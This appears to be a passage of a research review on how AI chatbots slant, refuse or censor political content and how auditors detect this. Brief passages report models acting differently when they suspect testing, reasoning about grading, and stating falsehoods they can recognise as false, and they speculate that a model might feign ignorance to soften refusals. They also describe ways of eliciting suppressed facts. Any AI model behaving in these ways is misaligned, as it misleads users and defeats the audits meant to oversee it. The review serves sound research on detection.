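The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. The conservative one focused more on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one focused more on an equitable society. A mayor can legitimately weigh any of these, so a user could check every statement and still not notice the slant.

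Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased version said it was likely or definitely biased. This looks much better than the 10% and 30% in the writing experiment, but the figures aren't comparable. Fisher and colleagues asked directly about bias, and some people will answer yes about any chatbot. To estimate how many really noticed, we also need the share of people who called the neutral version biased. If H is the share who say yes about a biased version, F the share who say yes about a neutral one, and people who notice nothing say yes at the rate F in both cases, then

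share who really noticed = (H − F) / (1 − F)

If H is 54% and F is 20%, about 43% of people noticed the bias. If F is 40%, the figure falls to 23%, and if F is 54%, people couldn't tell the versions apart at all. Fisher and colleagues considered only the bias that people missed in their analysis of noticing, so the 54% is best read as an upper limit.

People who noticed the bias moved about as far towards it as people who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing offers no protection. Only about 100 people noticed, and Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a protective effect. The people who noticed may also have received the most strongly biased answers, which could hide such an effect.

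### Seeing slant that may not be there

The researchers in these experiments introduced the slant themselves, so they could count the people who missed it. With an ordinary commercial model, nobody knows in advance whether an answer is slanted, and users can also mistake a fair answer for a slanted one.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected the largest set of judgments of political slant. They had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 assessments, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works. The respondents, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and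 OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

Many Democrats also saw a lean to the left. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects Republicans' distrust of technology companies, because people have little reason to complain of bias in their own favour. But this agreement doesn't prove that the answers were unfair. The topics mostly involved trade-offs between values, and facts can't settle where the middle lies on those. Readers may also see an accurate statement as partisan if it supports one party's position.

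It can be just as hard to establish that a model has no slant. Fisher and colleagues tested their neutral version with a standard political questionnaire, and it scored in the centre, partly because it declined to take a position on 76% of the items. Yet on the two topics that liberals usually support, conversations with it made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal. A participant who called the neutral version biased would have contradicted the questionnaire but might have been right about the model's effect.

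Slant was probably easier to see in the comparison by Westwood and colleagues than it is in daily use, because respondents saw two answers side by side and were asked about slant. Even so, they could judge only what the answers contained, so the ratings would not show whether both answers left out the same fact.

When Westwood and colleagues also instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, respondents perceived them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Ambivalence may be appropriate on a question such as the right level of taxation, but on a documented event it can be false balance, as when Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. A developer who trained a model only to seem neutral could therefore make this kind of slant worse.

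### Whether warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the change in participants' opinions. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

A larger experiment tested warnings about a different fault, chatbots' tendency to flatter users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI, the second's added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and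 the third's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

Telling people the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust) and see it as slightly less objective. The banners didn't reliably change whether people thought they had been in the right or whether they intended to repair the conflict.

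Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a warning can change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence. Their results suggest that the warnings may have helped a little, though a large benefit is unlikely. The stronger banners reduced people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below the smaller effects on trust. Neither result was statistically significant, but the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

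The experiments on warnings tested only general ones. A notice such as "This answer leaves out the number of deaths" would give the reader something definite to look up, and might work better. GPT-5 came close to giving such a notice in its answer to the firework question.

### How people react to refusals

Users notice a refusal without being told about it. They dislike being refused, and how much depends partly on the wording. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave some information or pointed them elsewhere.

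*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of reply. Each of 480 Americans read eight requests, such as one for classic jokes, and was asked to imagine having a particular innocent or harmful purpose for each. They then rated one reply to each request: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of related help, or a vague partial answer. The partial answer deliberately left out specifics and contained no sentence such as "I can't help with that".

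People liked full answers best and flat refusals least, even when the imagined purpose was harmful. Giving a reason for refusing helped somewhat, but of the four ways of withholding information, people preferred the vague answer. On every positive measure, the drop in score from a full answer to a vague one was less than half the drop to a flat refusal.

Those measures included transparency, and people rated a reply designed to hide a refusal as more transparent than one that plainly refused. They couldn't see what the vague answer had left out, so a company can't use such ratings to check whether its model is candid. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers as a design principle. This is defensible for requests that might be dangerous, but for questions about politics or history, the same kind of reply would be a quiet slant.

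Ratings also matter because developers use them in training. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, warn that a model trained on people's preferences may learn to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. They showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions each, with prepared replies. Some replies were true and some were false, and most participants also saw some refusals. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

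Preference training need not favour slant. Zheng and colleagues tested six automatic judges that score replies in place of people, and the judges often ranked the vague partial answer lowest. Training on these scores would push a model towards open refusals, even though users would have preferred something else.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether a reason makes a refusal more acceptable. The plain version was "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same words. The longer version added that the system had found conflicting information or too little relevant information. The table gives people's average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

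| Refusals among the 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers had assigned the reasons, so they weren't reports of what any model had found. That they helped anyway suggests a model could also make a refusal more acceptable by falsely claiming not to know the answer, at least if it didn't do this often.

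The refusals hardly affected people's overall opinion of the system. Their ratings, which covered trust, competence and the intention to use it again, didn't differ significantly whether or not the system refused or gave reasons. Nor did people consider the remaining answers more or less accurate when the system sometimes refused. If this also holds for political refusals, a user who gets one won't necessarily become suspicious of the service's other answers, including the slanted ones.

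It is far from certain that these findings apply to political refusals, because the questions excluded politics and every stated reason for refusing was a lack of knowledge rather than a prohibition. Users may infer something about the company when a model won't say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but a refusal to answer a general-knowledge question mostly suggests that the system has limits.

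For censorship, it matters most whether a refusal or notice leads people to consult another source. The closest measure in these studies is people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again. Flat refusals reduced it most in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and the stronger banners reduced it slightly in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. But someone can give up on a chatbot without looking for the missing fact, or find it elsewhere and still return to the chatbot. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues couldn't even rephrase a question, let alone consult another source.

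None of these experiments compares all three forms. Those on slant include no refusals, those on refusals include no political slant, and none shows people an answer that vanishes from the screen. A direct test could randomly show each participant a filter's notice, a trained refusal, a slanted account or a full answer about the same well-documented event. Participants could then use a search engine for a few minutes before answering questions about the event. The existing results suggest that they would rate the slanted account well above the filter's notice or the refusal. They would probably also search least after reading the slanted account, because it would seem to have answered their question, though this is a guess.

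## How can an outside auditor tell the three forms apart?

An ordinary user sees one answer, but an auditor can ask the same question hundreds of times, in several languages and through different versions of a service. A black-box audit, which uses only the inputs and outputs of a model or service, can often identify an external filter and sometimes trace a refusal to the model itself. Slant is harder to detect, because an auditor can find it only by comparing an answer with something else.

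### Separating filters from trained refusals

An error code is the clearest sign of a filter. A model only writes text, so if a service returns a moderation error instead of an answer, another program must have produced it. Services also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too many requests at once, so the auditor should send harmless questions at the same time and check that they go through. The lack of an error doesn't rule out a filter, since Doubao, for example, ends a blocked answer with an apology that looks like the model's own.

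Auditors also look for refusals that match word for word. A filter can insert a prewritten message, while a model picks its words partly at random and rarely gives exactly the same reply to different questions. Identical wording suggests a filter but doesn't prove it, because a model can also learn a stock apology in training. When CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's service, the model still often gave a one-line apology.

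Ablove and colleagues found that input filters are much more consistent than output filters, so repeating a question helps narrow down the cause of a refusal. If a service refuses in only six runs out of ten, the cause is probably an output filter or the model itself. If it refuses every time, the cause could be an input filter, an output filter or the model, since training can also make a model refuse almost every time.

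With an open-weight model, the auditor can send the same questions to the company's service and to a private copy. If the service refuses and the copy answers, the cause is probably something the company added, such as a filter or a system prompt. If both refuse, the model was trained to refuse, but the service may also have a filter. The same comparison can show whether a slanted answer comes from the weights.

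This only works if the two versions match. The company may have updated its model, and many people run quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) lists quantisation as a source of noise in a political questionnaire, along with language, wording and the format of the answer key.

Noels and colleagues found that Gemini refused more often with Google's default filters on than with the adjustable ones off, but they used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the first test and an experimental version for the second. Some of the difference may therefore come from the models. The error codes are better evidence of filtering, because they were far more common with the filters on.

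When a company doesn't publish its model's weights, an auditor can still compare its app with its API, as Willison did with the name David Mayer. This can reveal a filter that exists only in the app, but the API may have its own filters.

### Fourteen models on 2,371 political figures

Noels and colleagues looked for both refusals and omissions. They prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists and military figures. They used whichever of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) each model supported, and analysed 156,486 answers.

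The researchers divided refusals into three types. An error refusal is a moderation error returned in place of an answer. A canned refusal is text that appears word for word in at least a set number of replies. The rest are "generated", meaning the model probably wrote them itself. To find these, a judge model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. About 3.3% of the answers were refusals. Another 8.8% were mismatches, which the researchers discarded as hallucinations.

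Every model produced some generated refusals. The table shows where refusals were most common and which models gave signs of a filter.

| Model | Country | Language with most refusals | People it refused most often to discuss | Signs of a filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | China | Arabic | Born in China | Errors |
| Qwen | China | Arabic | Born in China | None |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu) | China | Little difference | No clear home-country pattern | Canned texts, rarely |
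| GigaChat and YandexGPT | Russia | Russian | Born in Russia | Canned texts |
| Gemini with default filters | US | Little difference | Born in the US and other developed countries | Errors, often |
| Claude and GPT-4o | US | Chinese | No clear home-country pattern | None |
| Mistral | France | Arabic | No clear home-country pattern | None |

Refusals about a provider's own country are therefore not unique to countries with strict censorship, and they don't by themselves show that a government asked for them. Some of the generated refusals may be harmless, because the model only said it didn't know the person. But Noels and colleagues point out that the model could have invented an answer instead, so unusual caution about certain people could still be censorship.

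To measure omissions, a second judge model checked each answer against three lists: the UN's development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and international crimes such as genocide and corruption. For each item, it recorded whether the answer described the person as having advanced the cause, harmed it, done both or done neither. An answer that left out a war crime, for example, counted as an omission if at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned that crime. In the group "other developed countries", at least one crime met this threshold for 310 people, and GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them.

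Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit the most, but they also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between 1,000 and 1,160 tokens, compared with about 2,900 for DeepSeek. Shorter answers leave out more on any subject, and Noels and colleagues didn't adjust for length. A fairer test would compare a model's omissions about people from its own country with its omissions about foreigners, since its answers are probably similar in length for both.

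The researchers conclude that a model usually censors by refusing or by omitting, and rarely does both. Wenxiaoyan, for example, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them, so an audit that counted only refusals would have made it look fairly open.

The pattern may partly result from the method, though. A refusal leaves no answer to check for omissions, so if a model refuses to discuss the most sensitive people, the omission test covers only the others. And YandexGPT ranked high on both measures.

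### When several models leave out the same fact

An auditor who uses agreement between models as the standard doesn't need to write a list of essential facts. But if enough models leave out the same fact, the fact stops being part of the standard.

When all 14 models give valid answers, at least 12 must mention a fact for it to reach the 80% threshold. If three leave it out, only 11 (79%) mention it, and the omission doesn't count against any of them. The panel contains exactly three Chinese models, so the test would miss a fact that all three suppressed, even if every other model mentioned it. If only the two Russian models suppressed a fact, 12 of 14 (86%) would still mention it, and the omission would count against both.

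Refusals have the opposite effect because the calculation excludes models that refuse. If one of the three Chinese models refused and the other two left out the fact, 11 of the remaining 13 models (85%) would mention it. The test would then flag the omission in the two that answered.

In the English answers, the models agreed on a crime for nine of the 57 figures born in China (16%), compared with 102 of 408 from other Asian countries (25%). This gap could come from the models omitting the same crimes or from a real difference in what those people did. With only nine people to check, one omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

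A lower threshold would catch more shared omissions but also treat more ordinary disagreement as censorship. Most of the panel is Western, and Noels and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the omissions of other models. If most models repeated a false accusation, the test would penalise a model that left it out. For well-documented events, a list of facts drawn up in advance from historical sources is probably a better standard than agreement among models.

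### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers have tested their own models for political slant, mostly on American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including refusals without a valid reason and "asymmetric coverage", which overlaps with quiet slant.

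The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower (less biased) than earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The test left out web search, where the choice of sources can slant an answer.

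The next month, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test that compares answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair has one request from each side of a political divide, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and also checked whether the tested model refused or acknowledged opposing views.

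In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%. Anthropic used system prompts for Grok, Llama and its own models but not for GPT-5 or Gemini, so small differences between the scores are weak evidence of differences between the models.

Anthropic still uses the test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. With scores this high, the test can now barely distinguish the best models. Anthropic also notes that updates to the test change older models' scores, so figures from different system cards aren't comparable.

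Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested for subtler differences. They paired subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, rather than opposing sides of one issue, and made the same request about both. One leading model gave answers about Christianity and Islam that might each seem reasonable on its own. It wrote a long numbered list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole, then offered a shorter critique that mostly blamed extremists and governments.

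One judge prompt scored how helpful each answer was. Another compared the tone and framing of the two answers, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and uneven demands for proof. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on several models. The last two rows show an open-weight model before and after they trained it to treat paired subjects consistently.

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Helpfulness | Consistent tone and framing |
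| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 73% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 79% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 72% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 98% | 95% | 62% |

A model can evidently help both sides equally and still describe them differently. The 38% for GPT-5.5 is an average score, not the share of its pairs that were fair. The judge scored each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A judge with a list of 38 faults will also find at least one in most long answers. And some differences may be justified, since Obama and Reagan did different things.

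Measuring both consistency and helpfulness prevents a model from passing by being equally evasive about everything. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instruction, tone and framing became more consistent, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, because they choose the questions and often the grader. Anthropic has reduced this problem by publishing its questions and grading instructions.

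### The same question in several languages

In *Clash of Languages*, the largest recent test of slant across languages, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, they collected ten texts supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in all. They then measured where the neutral texts fell between the supporting and opposing texts that the same model had written in the same language.

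Language explained 62% of the systematic variation, mostly in combination with the topic, and the choice of model explained 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Lim and Röttger found a much smaller gap between the effects of language and model origin, but they studied issues about China and the United States, where origin probably matters more.

Only 12% of the variation was systematic, though. The other 88% was between texts that the same model wrote in the same language and on the same topic, in response to different prompts. The split stayed the same when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so the wording of the prompts was probably the main cause. An auditor who asks one question in English and one in Chinese may therefore be measuring the effect of the wording rather than the language.

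Translation adds to this problem because it also changes the wording. Replacing one neutral phrase with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral position by 0.163 points on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of each phrase, so they can't fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation.

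The method can also miss censorship. If a model never mentioned the killings of 1989, whether it was arguing for the government, against it or writing neutrally, its neutral texts could still fall exactly midway between the other two.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor asks a question 100 times and gets no refusals. If the model refuses with probability p each time, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

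p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A hundred answers to the same question without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the service would refuse about 30,000 times if people asked the question a million times. For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Five runs without a refusal rule out only rates above 45%.

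OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Slant usually requires more answers, because the auditor has to detect a difference between two rates. Suppose 50% of a model's answers in English favour a government and 55% of its answers in Chinese do. The number of answers needed in each language is approximately

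n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per language. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more answers.

| Change in favourable answers | Answers needed per group |
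| --- | --- |
| 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | about 385 |
| 50% to 70% | about 90 |

These numbers hold only if every answer is independent, but answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other. If the auditor collects m answers per wording and their correlation is ρ, the auditor must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per wording and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 1,560 becomes about 5,800. Writing more versions of a question is usually better than repeating one version.

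### Errors in the measurements

Even a large sample can give the wrong result if the auditor miscounts refusals. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses polite evasions and wrongly counts answers that contain the phrase for another reason. Amayuelas and colleagues made a separate phrase list for each language and checked every match by hand. The hand check removes false matches but doesn't find refusals that use none of the phrases.

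A judge model can detect a wider range of refusals, but it also makes mistakes. When Gemini replied that there were two famous people named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, the judge used by Noels and colleagues classified the reply as a refusal.

Estimates of slant also vary between judge models. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges from different developers assess the same pairs, and the estimates of the even-handed share ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. The topics with the most uneven answers were the same for all three judges. Judges are probably more reliable for comparisons, such as those between topics, than for measuring an overall level of bias.

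Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of judgments about even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But if most pairs of answers pass, judges will often agree by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue is complex and people disagree. A judge that accepts such answers will miss some quiet slant.

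A judge may also prefer answers from related models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used one Claude model to write training examples and another to judge the results, and warns that the measured improvement may partly reflect this preference. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge in a comparison that included GPT-5.5, though they report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. It is safer to use judges from several developers and have people check a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer.

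Forced choices can make a slight preference look extreme, because a model that only slightly preferred one party could pick it nearly every time. In October 2026, researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

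Tests with open-ended questions support that objection. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterms in the last days before the vote. Only two of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a Swedish study of about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's stood out on migration, crime and gender.

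Yes-or-no questions, such as those in the test by Yadav and colleagues, have a related weakness, because a model might say it can answer questions about a topic and then refuse to answer them.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, since two nearly identical requests with the political sides swapped don't look much like ordinary use. OpenAI describes cases in which GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how its work would be graded. If a model answers more carefully when it suspects a test, an audit will underestimate its slant. Auditors can reduce this risk by using questions that real people have asked and by not sending both halves of a pair in the same conversation. Publishing the questions lets others check the audit but also lets developers train on them.

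Finally, the service may vary between users and from day to day. In the ChatGPT study, participants used their own accounts and asked each question twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, but an audit from a new account would miss it.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, avoids such changes by testing only open-weight models, fixing each model's version and storing every answer. Auditors of a hosted service can store the answers too, but they can't stop the company from updating the model. If they ask all the English questions on Monday and all the Chinese ones on Tuesday, the effect of an update on Monday night could look like a difference between languages. Alternating the two languages throughout the test avoids this.

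## What does access to a model's weights add?

An auditor can run every test described so far without seeing inside the model. A white-box audit also uses the weights and the activations they produce. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, so researchers can check whether a model has stored a fact that its answer leaves out, or how close it came to refusing a question it answered.

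### Whether the model knows what it withholds

A model that never mentions the Tiananmen killings of 1989 may not have learned about them, or later training may have taught it to withhold what it learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies the second possibility, using questions that Chinese models answer falsely. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and the researchers kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used ten to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test.

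To get a list of correct facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that answers such questions accurately, answer each question 20 times. They split the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had Gemini 3 Flash check them. This produced over 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. For a question about symbols that people in China use to remember 4 June 1989, the facts included candles and the image of "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks.

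Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, then answered each question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash scored every answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded which facts it mentioned or contradicted. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always been committed to protecting them. But the models occasionally answered such questions truthfully. One detailed and correct answer is good evidence that the weights contain the information, and an auditor can get such an answer just by asking repeatedly. The researchers also got the models to reveal much more of the withheld information, in one case 73% of the facts instead of 26%, without training them on anything related to these subjects.

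### Whether a model can recognise its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues then tested whether the models could distinguish their true answers from their false ones. They labelled an answer truthful if it scored above 50, mentioned more than half of the facts and contradicted none. They labelled it untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned no more than half of the facts. They left out answers that met neither definition.

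The simplest detector was a question. The researchers showed the model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. They measured the results by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of untruthful answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed)

Ordinary accuracy could be misleading here, because if 90% of the answers were untruthful, a detector that flagged every answer would be right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

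By this measure, the Qwen models judged their own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Casademunt and colleagues treat GPT-4.1-mini's result as the upper bound because that model isn't censored. A model can therefore give users a false account and still classify the same account as false when it seems to come from another source.

Asking a model whether its last answer contained errors worked less well. Qwen3-32B raised more false alarms, and the smaller model reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

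Neither of these tests needs the weights, but the researchers also trained probes, which do. They used 306 pairs of identical statements, with one statement in each pair following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate, so the probes had to learn from the difference in the activations. The probe did nearly as well as asking the model to judge the answer on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one. It uses less compute because the model doesn't have to write a second answer.

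The result may not carry over to quiet slant. Slanted answers often get most facts right but contradict an important one, and the researchers would have left such answers out because they fall between the two labels. The untruthful group also mixes answers that state something false with answers that only omit most of the facts, so we can't tell how well the models detect omission on its own. And a model might flag an answer because it is full of official phrases, regardless of what it omits. Rewriting the true and false answers in the same neutral style would test for this.

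### Missing or suppressed?

A model that states a withheld fact under some conditions must have learned it, but a model that never states the fact may also have learned it, because the auditor's methods may have failed to elicit it. The smaller Qwen model gave worse answers than the larger one, and Casademunt and colleagues can't say whether this was due to stronger censorship or lower general ability.

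The auditor also has to rule out lucky guesses. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time, and there would be about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right out of 20.

A useful test is to compare the sensitive facts with equally obscure facts about uncontroversial events. If a model produces neither, it probably never learned them. If it produces only the uncontroversial ones, the developer may have filtered the sensitive facts out of the training text, or the model may still contain them but not output them. The comparison shows that the two subjects were treated differently, but not whether the knowledge is still in the model.

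### How close a model is to refusing

Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. An auditor with the weights can read these probabilities directly. Suppose a model begins its answer to a question with "Sorry" 0.2% of the time. An auditor who saw only the answers would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of catching one such refusal, while an auditor with the weights could read the 0.2% probability from a single run.

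Researchers often compare two possible first words. The model gives each word a raw score, z, and the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

z(Sorry) − z(Okay) = ln[p(Sorry) / p(Okay)]

A difference of −5 means that "Sorry" is about 1/150 as likely as "Okay", and a difference of −2 means about 1/7 as likely. The second model is much closer to refusing, but if those were the only likely first words, it would still have about an even chance of completing five runs without a refusal. Cyberey and Evans measure a request's position along the refusal direction in the activations, which also shows how close the model is to refusing.

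Like a search for apologies, these measurements miss a model that starts politely and then changes the subject.

### Mapping the subjects a model refuses

The auditor also needs to know which questions to ask. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to find a model's refused subjects without a prepared list. Their program gets the model to name sensitive subjects, tests whether the model refuses requests about each one and, like a web crawler, uses the refused subjects to find more.

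They checked the method on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. The data cover 36 topics. The crawler found 30 of them within 1,000 prompts according to the paper's breakdown by category, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler hardly improved on direct questioning for this model. Most of the topics that both methods missed were harmless, such as a user sharing a dream.

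The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. It found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, COVID-19 and censorship. Rager and colleagues say direct questions failed to reveal these refusals. They also ran the crawler on Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All these models refused similar requests about crime but differed sharply on politics.

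In the DeepSeek model, 96% of refusals came with thought suppression, the empty reasoning section described earlier. But only 60% of answers with an empty reasoning section were refusals. The others included short answers to harmless questions and longer ones that repeated official positions, so an auditor can treat an empty section as a warning sign but not as proof.

The crawler requires more control over a model's output than most companies' APIs allow, although Anthropic's API allowed it for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, which is a clearer benefit of having the weights than anything in the lie-detection results. The crawler detects only refusals, and Rager and colleagues note that it can't distinguish refusals the developer intended from those that occur because the model generalised too far from its training.

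### Comparing the features of two models

Other researchers look for differences between models without asking about any particular subject. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder extended to two models. The crosscoder learns a list of features from which it can rebuild the activations that both models produce for the same text.

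An ordinary crosscoder favours features that the models have in common, because a shared feature reduces the error for both at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model. If a and b are the activations of models A and B, training minimises

error = |a − â|² + |b − b̂|²

The crosscoder rebuilds model A's activations (â) from the shared features and A's own features, and model B's activations (b̂) from the shared features and B's own. A feature reserved for Qwen therefore can't help rebuild Llama's activations.

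The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 100 million pairs of tokens from web pages and conversations. One feature found only in Qwen seemed to represent agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered more truthfully when the researchers suppressed the feature and wrote propaganda when they amplified it. They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the claim that Chinese loans trap poorer countries in debt.

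Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism that the other model lacked. Amplifying it produced strong assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. A Claude model rated answers to 30 prompts, and by its ratings each of the two main features had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

Turning Qwen's feature down removed a refusal, and turning it up produced slant. This suggests that refusal and slant share part of a mechanism on these subjects, even if political refusals are partly separate from safety refusals. Llama may still have a concept of the Party's positions, represented in another way or spread over several features.

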